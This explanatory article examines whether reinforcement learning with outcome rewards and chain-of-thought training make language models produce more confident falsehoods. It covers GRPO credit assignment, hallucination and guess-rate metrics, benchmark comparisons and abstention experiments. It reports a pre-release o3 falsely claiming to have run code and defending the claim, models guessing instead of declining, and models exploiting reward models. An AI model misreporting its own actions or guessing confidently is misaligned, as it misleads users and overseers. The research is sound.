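# Do reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning make language models more convincingly wrong?

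## What are outcome rewards and chains of thought, and what counts as a plausible error?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long series of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Most often the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

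Reasoning models are far better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. People disagree about whether the training behind this improvement also makes them produce more fluent, confident falsehoods. The question drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 made more false claims about people than the older o1. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a model was trained, what that training rewarded, and what researchers counted as an error.

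### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage with likely-sounding text. But Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. Developers address this difference with several further kinds of training, together called post-training.

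The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on a small set of good answers. Ouyang's team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and fine-tuned the model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. Distillation works the same way, except that another model, usually a stronger one, writes the answers.

Reinforcement learning from human preferences does not require a reference answer. People rank several outputs for the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This rewards answers that the reward model predicts people would prefer. It rewards truth only to the extent that the people ranking can recognise it and care about it.

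Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the model's output. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*. They used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. For the mathematics problems, the program extracted the final answer and compared it with a reference. A match received a reward of 10, and anything else received 0. Most accounts use 1 instead of 10. This is an outcome reward because it doesn't depend on the steps that led to the answer.

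### From prompting trick to training target

The chain of thought began as a way of writing prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did not retrain the model, but put eight worked examples before a question, each showing the steps as well as the answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The question that followed was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model output 27 when the examples contained only answers. With the steps included, it produced 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave 9 as the answer.

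Before chain-of-thought prompting, Nye and colleagues had used intermediate computations called "scratchpads" in both prompts and fine-tuning, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question can also bring out a chain of thought without worked examples. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe this variant alongside the original in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*.

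Writing out a chain of thought can help because a model produces each token from all the text so far, so it can use each finished step when writing the next. Wei and colleagues tested whether the order mattered by having the model write its reasoning after the answer. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning.

In reasoning models, training shapes the chain of thought itself. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, described reinforcement learning through which the model "learns to hone its chain of thought". Users of o1 saw the answer and the model's summary of the chain, but not the raw chain.

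The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described its training method in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to proper use of the tags. For code, a compiler and test cases checked the answer. DeepSeek-AI deliberately did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

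DeepSeek-AI trained the released model, R1, in four stages. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand example chains, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on a mix of reasoning and ordinary tasks, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that combined checkable rewards with preference-based ones. The company also distilled several smaller models, which learned to produce chains of thought by imitation. The label "reasoning model" therefore covers both these distilled models and R1-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning after pretraining. Wang and colleagues note that the architecture of reasoning models shows no obvious difference from that of earlier chat models, so any difference in behaviour must come from training or from writing at length.

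### How a score becomes a change in the model

A single score of 1 carries little information, since the question may have been trivial. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and R1 used, therefore compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question. The model answers the question G times and collects rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

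$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. With right-or-wrong rewards and k correct attempts the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, here √12/8, or about 0.433. Then:

- each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73;
- each of the other six gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58.

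Training makes every token of the two correct attempts more likely and every token of the other six less likely, in proportion to those numbers. All the tokens in an attempt share one value. If a correct attempt ran to 3,000 tokens and included a muddled detour, the detour gets +1.73 along with everything else. An attempt that ended in "I don't know" would earn 0 from an ordinary checker and so get −0.58, the same as a confident wrong answer. (Paying 10 for a correct answer instead of 1 would change none of this, because the numerator and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold.)

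The advantage also depends on how rare success was. If only 1 of the 8 attempts had been correct, it would have received about +2.65. If all 8 had been correct, or all 8 wrong, the question would have contributed nothing, because there would have been no difference to learn from. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the chance of this as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the model's success rate on the question and G is the number of attempts. For a question that the model solves 5% of the time, this happens in about two out of three groups of 8. They also show that the overall push on the model from one question points from the average wrong attempt towards the average right one, with a strength equal to the standard deviation of the rewards, so the push is strongest when half the attempts are correct.

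Variants of GRPO change this arithmetic a little. Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, which would turn the values above into +0.75 and −0.25, and DAPO discards groups whose attempts all receive the same reward. Both still give every token in an attempt the same credit. GRPO as DeepSeek-AI ran it also limits how far one update can change the model and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, but neither mechanism depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

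The alternative is a process reward, which scores each step of the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a separate model does the scoring, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. A bad step can then lose credit even when the answer is right. This requires a way to judge the steps, and DeepSeek-AI chose not to use neural reward models for R1-Zero, for either outcomes or steps, because it had seen models learn to exploit such reward models during large-scale training.

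### What counts as an error

People usually call a language model's falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define them as "plausible falsehoods", which excludes misspellings and gibberish. Wang and colleagues argue that reasoning models pose a particular risk because their orderly, coherent prose makes false statements look more reliable and makes them harder to catch. Researchers study at least three different failures under the name "hallucination".

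One kind of plausible error is the false fact. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if the date was known. It gave three different wrong dates in three tries. Facts like this follow no pattern, so a model that has not stored the date cannot work it out. Some researchers also use the word "hallucination" for statements that contradict the prompt or that the supplied documents do not support, such as a detail in a summary that is not in the original.

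Another kind of error is the invalid step, a mistake inside the chain that may or may not make the answer wrong. In the cafeteria problem, a chain could contain the steps 23 − 20 = 4 and 4 + 6 = 9. The two mistakes cancel, so the answer is correct and the chain earns the full outcome reward. In 2022, Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in correct answers and found two lucky ones, which had reached the answer by coincidence.

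Another kind of error is answering a question that has no answer. If the cafeteria problem left out how many apples the cook bought, 9 or any other number would be wrong, and the right response would be to say that a figure is missing. A model could be excellent at arithmetic and still fail here, because it has to notice that the problem cannot be solved.

Unfaithful reasoning differs from all of these. A chain of thought is unfaithful when it does not reflect what actually produced the answer, even if every sentence in it is true. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but they left open what the model had computed.

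### Measuring errors and restraint

A model abstains when it declines to answer, and how a study treats abstention can decide which model looks worse. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and abstains on 16. Its error rate is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, 24%. Its guess rate is the share of the 40 questions it did not get right where it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, which is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

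The same model, on the same afternoon, thus has a failure rate of 24% or 60%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, call the guess rate the "hallucination rate", and a reader who takes it for the share of answers that are false will badly misread it. Two more invented models show how far the measures can drift apart:

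| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate | Guess rate | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 24 | 16 | 24% | 60% | 71% |
| Same knowledge, never declines | 64 | 36 | 0 | 36% | 100% | 64% |
| Knows much more, rarely declines | 90 | 9 | 1 | 9% | 90% | 91% |

The middle model has the same knowledge as the original but guesses on the 16 questions that the original declined, and gets four right by chance. This raises both its accuracy and its number of false answers. The bottom model gives far fewer false answers than the original but has a much higher guess rate, because it hardly ever declines a question it can't answer correctly.

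Small choices in grading matter too. Jackson and colleagues instruct each model to answer only if confident, and models would probably abstain less without that instruction. They also keep a separate class for partly correct answers, which count in the denominator of the guess rate but not the numerator. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI present SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, and grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong name followed by "I am not totally sure" still counts as incorrect rather than as an abstention.

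Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 75% confidence, three quarters of them are correct. A common measure, used by the Korean benchmark *KoSimpleQA* (2025), is the expected calibration error. It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If half the answers come with 90% confidence but are right 70% of the time, and the other half come with 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, the error is 10 percentage points. *KoSimpleQA* computes it only over questions the model attempted, so it doesn't measure whether the model should have declined the rest. A model that is right only 30% of the time can still be well calibrated if it gives its answers at 30% confidence.

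### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

People who say that reasoning makes models more convincingly wrong may be claiming any of three things. The weakest claim is that reasoning models err more than other models. Comparing finished models on one benchmark can support this claim, but only for that benchmark and measure. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) records a disagreement over whether the claim holds for models that have been through full post-training.

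A stronger claim is that reasoning training causes the extra errors. Comparing two released models cannot show this, because they usually differ in size, data and several stages of training. Showing it requires measuring one model before and after a single stage of training, or comparing two copies whose training differs in only one respect.

The most specific claim is that a particular mechanism causes the errors, and there are four main candidates. The reward may encourage guessing. It may reinforce bad steps in attempts that reach a correct answer. An early mistake in the chain of thought may carry through to the answer. Or the people and models that judge the output may prefer reasoning that merely sounds right. To test any of these, an experimenter has to change the suspected part, for instance by giving some reward for "I don't know", and see whether the errors change. Training could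 well raise the error rate for a reason other than the favoured explanation, and a mechanism that is real in a small experiment might contribute very little to a released model's errors.

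## Do reasoning models state more falsehoods than other models?

Some do and some don't, and whether a model does better or worse than its non-reasoning counterpart can depend on the test. The argument started with figures in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) that OpenAI (2025) published for o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, an in-house set of questions and publicly available facts about people, the hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, even though o3 was more capable than o1.

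All three are reasoning models, so these figures alone can't show how reasoning models compare with others. The news story *OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) added scores for two non-reasoning models, taken from OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-4.5:

| Model | Reasoning model? | PersonQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 16% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 19% |
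| GPT-4o | No | 30% |
| o3 | Yes | 33% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 48% |

Reasoning models have the lowest rate and the two highest. o3 is only slightly worse than GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model that was widely used at the time. OpenAI expected o4-mini, as a smaller model, to know less about the world and hallucinate more.

PersonQA is also hard to interpret. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) could find no further details of the test, and doubted that the rise from 16% to 33% deserved dozens of headlines. The ranking was different on a benchmark that measures how often models invent details when summarizing about 1,000 public documents. The same news story listed rates of 0.8% for o3-mini, a reasoning model, at its high setting, 1.2% for GPT-4.5 and 1.5% for GPT-4o. A model can have a low rate on this benchmark and a high one on PersonQA because the documents supply the facts, so it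 doesn't need to remember them.

### Did o3 simply make more claims?

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces both more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones. The system card gives both accuracy and hallucination rates, so readers can check this.

First, though, it matters what the hallucination rate is a share of, and the card does not define it precisely. It is probably the share of all questions, which makes it an error rate. Accuracy and hallucination rate never add up to more than 100%. For o4-mini on SimpleQA they leave 1% over, and Kalai and colleagues give 1% as that model's abstention rate on SimpleQA. On that reading, the other columns follow by arithmetic:

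| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Guess rate | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% | 75% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% | 64% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% | 43% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% | 52% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% | 20% |

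o3 did make more claims. Out of every 100 PersonQA questions it answered 92, against 63 for o1. Those 29 additional answers brought 12 more correct ones and 17 more wrong ones.

But the greater number of answers explains only part of the increase in errors. If o3 had answered 92 questions and been right 75% of the time, as o1 was, it would have given about 23 wrong answers, but it gave 33. So answering more questions accounts for roughly 7 of the 17 additional errors, and lower average reliability accounts for the other 10. One would expect this from a model that starts answering questions its predecessor found too hard. About 41% of the net additional answers were right, which is far too high for blind guessing at facts about people. In many of these cases, o3 probably had some relevant knowledge and answered where o1 would not have.

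We can't tell from the totals whether o3 also got worse on questions that o1 answered correctly. Saying that o3 made more claims also doesn't explain why it answered more often. OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research.

SimpleQA shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, because o1 already answered 91% of the questions. o3 answered practically all of them, and its accuracy was two points higher than o1's while its error rate was seven points higher.

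In the same month, the research lab Transluce described another kind of falsehood in a pre-release version of o3. The model claimed to have done things it could not do, such as running code on a laptop, and defended these claims when users questioned them. Transluce offered several hypotheses. One was that outcome rewards reinforce a correct answer however the model arrived at it. Another was that OpenAI's models lost access to their earlier chains of thought as a conversation went on, so o3 no longer had a record of how it had reached an answer when a user asked. A benchmark like PersonQA would miss this behaviour because none of its questions are about what the model itself has done.

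### Opposite results for DeepSeek-R1

Academic researchers could more easily compare DeepSeek-R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3, because both are public and were built from the same base model. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found R1 less truthful than V3, but *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found R1 more accurate.

| Test | What the model does | V3 | R1 | Change | Source |
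|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answers questions that invite common misconceptions | 53.0 | 45.2 | −7.8 | Li and Ng |
| HaluEval-QA | Picks the correct one of two answers | 70.6 | 51.8 | −18.8 | Li and Ng |
| HalluQA | Answers questions in Chinese | 59.1 | 51.1 | −8.0 | Li and Ng |
| SimpleQA | Recalls obscure facts | 23.8 | 28.5 | +4.7 | Yao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Recalls trivia | 76.8 | 79.0 | +2.2 | Yao and colleagues |

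Higher scores are better throughout. For TruthfulQA and HalluQA, Li and Ng used other language models to judge whether each answer was truthful. For SimpleQA and TriviaQA, Yao's team used the model Qwen3-32B to compare each answer with a reference. Yao's team also removed the Wikipedia excerpts that normally come with TriviaQA, so that the tested models had to answer from memory.

Li and Ng drew a broad conclusion from six pairs of models: after large-scale reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning on long chains of thought, models hallucinate far more. They suspected outcome rewards and offered a theoretical argument for it. Yao and colleagues thought that the answer depended on how a developer had made the reasoning model, and sorted twelve models by training route. The figures below are accuracy, first for the non-reasoning counterpart and then for the reasoning model:

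| Training route | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
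| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation alone | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models with both stages improved on both tests. Most of the others lost accuracy, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost two thirds of its TriviaQA score.

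Some of these differences are very small. GLM-4-Z1-32B gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is also about 0.6 points, so the gain could easily be noise. R1's 4.7-point difference is about five standard errors and almost certainly real. In the Qwen3-32B row, unlike the others, Yao's team compared the same model with and without a chain of thought. That difference reflects the effect of writing a chain of thought when answering and can't show the effect of training.

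The group trained with both stages also shares no starting model with either of the other groups, so it may have improved for reasons other than combining the stages. Qwen2.5-32B appears in both of the other groups. It lost accuracy on both tests in each group, and lost more with reinforcement learning alone. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared released models without training any themselves, and call for experiments with stricter controls.

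The two papers largely agree about distilled models and disagree mainly about R1 itself. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which appears in both, did worse than its counterpart on all five tests. Outcome rewards, which Li and Ng suspect are the cause, don't easily explain this result, because DeepSeek-AI never applied reinforcement learning to that model. R1 might have picked up a habit from its rewards and passed it on through its outputs, but R1 did much better than its distilled copies on all three of Li and Ng's tests.

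### Worse than a coin toss

Before trying to reconcile the results, it is worth looking at the largest drops in Li and Ng's data, because they are hard to believe as measurements of truthfulness. HaluEval-QA offers two answers, one of them correct. A coin would score 50%. The scores of the reasoning models Li and Ng tested include:

- o1: 70.2%
- DeepSeek-R1: 51.8%
- R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: 33.5%
- QwQ-32B: 29.6%
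- R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: 24.8%
- R1-Distill-Llama-8B: 14.6%
- R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: 11.6%

Random guessing would get about half of these questions right. To score 11.6% by actually choosing between the answers, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would have to recognise the correct answer nearly nine times in ten and then pick the other one. Cleverly written wrong answers may explain why the ordinary chat models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored below 50%, at 38.4% and 36.7%, but they are unlikely to explain a score as low as 11.6%.

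It is much more likely that the models often failed to give a usable answer. Li and Ng's prompt asked for reasoning and answer in separate tags, as DeepSeek-AI's template for R1-Zero did. A response that ran past the length limit, left out the tags or gave something other than one of the two answers would presumably have scored zero. If R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's usable answers were random guesses, its score of 11.6% means that it gave one on only about 23% of the questions. The same calculation gives 59% for QwQ-32B.

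Li and Ng give direct evidence that such failures counted as hallucinations, at least for R1. They read 200 cases that V3 had got right and R1 had got wrong, and sorted them by cause. Most involved faulty reasoning steps, but one of the four categories, "Others", included incomplete outputs and answers that did not match the reference. They published no such breakdown for the distilled models, so we cannot tell how much of the drop is due to format.

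The choice of comparison model probably also exaggerates the drop. Li and Ng compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, but DeepSeek-AI built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, so some of the difference in factual knowledge may predate distillation.

Yao and colleagues' results have a milder version of the same problem. In one example they classify as a hallucination, DeepMath-Zero repeats a made-up quotation until it runs out of room and never answers. They found such repetition in 14.7% of the model's wrong outputs on TriviaQA. Since the model got 65.6% of the questions wrong, loops affected at most about 10 questions in 100. They can therefore explain at most about half of its 20-point drop, and the rest must have some other cause.

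### How R1 can be both better and worse

Formatting problems might explain part of R1's poor result on HaluEval-QA, where it chose the right answer little more often than chance, while V3 did so 70.6% of the time. They are a less obvious explanation for its results on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, where it wrote free-form answers. Two other differences between the papers matter for those two benchmarks.

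One difference is in what the tests require. A model can fail TruthfulQA even if it has learned the relevant facts, because the questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions. SimpleQA covers facts that few documents mention, so the usual difficulty is recalling them. A long chain of thought could plausibly improve recall without helping a model avoid misconceptions. It could even give the model more chances to reason its way into one.

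The other is how they treat a model that declines to answer. Yao and colleagues report only accuracy, so "I don't know" counts the same as a false statement, while TruthfulQA's own rules count a non-committal reply as truthful. If R1 answers more often than V3, its lucky guesses would raise its accuracy on SimpleQA and its unlucky ones would lower its truthfulness on TruthfulQA, so both papers would be right. Neither paper reports how often the two models declined, so this is a guess, but accuracy and error rate can rise together. On PersonQA, o3's accuracy was 12 points higher than o1's and its error rate was 17 points higher, so a study that measured only accuracy would have rated o3 as more factual.

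For this reason, Yao and colleagues' tables are weaker evidence about falsehoods than the paper's title suggests. R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which leaves 71.5%, compared with 76.2% for V3. An unknown share of those remaining responses were false statements, so R1 could have made fewer false statements than V3 or considerably more. The TriviaQA result is more informative because R1 got so many questions right that at most 21% of its answers can have been wrong.

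Li and Ng's results also include a counterexample to their general claim. o1 beat GPT-4o on all three of their tests, by 62.4 to 59.0 on TruthfulQA, 70.2 to 62.6 on HaluEval-QA and 56.0 to 53.1 on HalluQA. This pair was not among the six on which they based the claim. o1 also did better on PersonQA, where its hallucination rate was about half of GPT-4o's. OpenAI has not published enough about the two models to show whether reasoning training caused the difference, but all four results contradict a rule that reasoning models hallucinate more.

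### Newer reasoning models

OpenAI itself soon released a reasoning model that behaved very differently from o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues compared the two on SimpleQA in September 2025:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guess rate | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 46% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the others.) o4-mini answered 51 more questions in every 100 but got only two more right. Almost all of its additional answers were false, which makes them much worse than o3's additional answers on PersonQA. A ranking by accuracy would still have put o4-mini first.

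When Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark two months later, the leading models varied a great deal in how often they answered wrongly. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much a model thinks before answering) and Grok 4 both got 39% of the questions right, the highest accuracy at the time. Jackson and colleagues reported guess rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. This means GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, a quarter more than Grok 4, which answered about 39% wrongly.

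Jackson and colleagues also score each model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. At least one non-reasoning model, the large Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, scored higher than a far more capable reasoning model, Kimi K2 Thinking from late 2025. Jackson and colleagues concluded that a model's general intelligence does not reliably predict its factual knowledge or how often it guesses.

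By autumn 2026 the differences had become larger. The table gives guess rates that Artificial Analysis reported for reasoning models:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Reported | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | September 2026 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
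| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October 2026 | 4% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guess rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. In contrast, gpt-5-thinking-mini's lower guess rate came with slightly lower accuracy.

Guess rates across these months are not fully comparable, because Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of the test in October. It removed questions that were no longer difficult enough, and lists the new version as having 3,000 questions, half as many as before. This should affect accuracy more than guess rates, which leave out correct answers, but the rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may still partly reflect the change in questions. Guess rates may also depend on effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon a guess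 rate of 4% at medium effort, against the 11% reported at high effort.

The most accurate model on the new version was Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, with 79% right and an index of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its guess rate was still about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. If Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it fails to get right, its error rate over all questions can't be higher than 4%, whatever its accuracy. Argon would probably be the better choice where a wrong answer would do serious harm, even though Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right.

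OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra are far lower than the outside ones. In September 2026 it reported hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies of the launch announcement to show that OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then changed them back by the next day. A spokesperson attributed such differences to ordinary noise between evaluation runs and to corrections. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the test and omitted even the number of questions. We therefore can't tell what the 4.2% is a percentage of. It does not contradict Artificial Analysis's 51%, which is a guess rate on difficult questions. Both tests do show a large improvement from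 one model to the next.

### What the spread among reasoning models implies

All six models in the autumn table reason before they answer, and their guess rates run from 4% to 92%. Users can therefore infer very little about how often a model will guess from the fact that it is a reasoning model. Training a model to reason also doesn't have to produce a high guess rate, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a low one.

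Reasoning training could still cause falsehoods despite this spread. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may push every model towards guessing, while some developers counteract this in another part of training and others don't try or don't succeed. But the same spread would appear if the training had no effect on guessing and developers had different preferences about when a model should decline to answer, so we can't tell which explanation is right by comparing finished models.

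Comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning ones would help, but hardly any suitable non-reasoning models are left, since developers now train almost all of their strongest models to reason. The non-reasoning models that rank near the top for low guess rates can be tiny. In one earlier edition of the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues introduced, the lowest guess rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model with about a billion parameters. In another edition, a reasoning model, Grok 4.20, had the lowest rate. A very small model can reach 1% by declining to answer nearly every question, which is sensible when it knows so little, but its score doesn't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would guess without its reasoning training.

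## Does reasoning training itself cause the increase?

Reasoning training can cause the increase, at least in small models. After reinforcement learning on math problems that all have answers, models with a few billion parameters mostly stop flagging questions that have none. The same experiments suggest that the cause is what the training rewards, and a modest change to the training problems largely corrects the behavior. It is much less clear whether written reasoning makes it worse.

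Comparing released models can't establish whether reasoning training itself causes the increase, because even pairs with a shared base model, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, differ in more than one part of their later training. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources for a case where a single change, with everything else held fixed, made a model better at reasoning but less factually reliable. They found none, even after relaxing their statistical requirements. The twelve pairs that Yao and colleagues compared didn't qualify because data, rewards and optimization method all varied together.

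Yu and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that there is no effect. They want an experiment that starts several training runs from one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model), randomly assigns the runs different rewards, holds data and budget fixed, and repeats everything with several random seeds. Nobody has run quite this experiment for factual reliability. The closest experiments mostly measure whether a model declines to answer when it should, which is a narrower question.

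### Training only on problems that have answers

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on, with an ordinary outcome reward. They told the models they could reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but every problem in the standard training set had an answer, so that reply never received a reward.

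The researchers then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 math word problems from UMWP, 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware (one asks where all aliens are located), and 246 competition problems that they had made unanswerable themselves. After training, all four models refused less often on all three sets. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models' rates fell to 1% or less.

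One example shows how convincing the resulting errors can be. In the problem, one number is erased from a list of consecutive positive integers, the remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the missing number. The original version specified that the list starts at 1, but Song and colleagues had deleted that. The model with standard training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and correctly derived from this that the missing number was 37. A reader who checked the algebra would find nothing wrong, and 37 fits all the information given, but so do 7, 21 and 40 if the list has a different length.

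Song and colleagues measured each model before and after one stage of training, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain the drop in refusals. But they did not train a comparison model on the same problems by another method. Supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 problems with definite answers might have reduced refusals too.

### Adding problems that don't have answers

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the altered problems. Two of the researchers read a sample and found that about 87% were unanswerable. Each cell in the table shows the result of standard training, followed by the result with the unanswerable problems mixed in. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and AMC 2023 is a school competition.

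| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

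Both versions of each of the three larger models went through the same reinforcement learning and wrote out their reasoning. Only a tenth of their training problems differed, yet their refusal rates on UMWP differed by nearly 80 percentage points. This is strong evidence that neither reinforcement learning nor chain-of-thought reasoning forces a model to answer unanswerable problems, and that it matters far more whether training ever rewards declining to answer.

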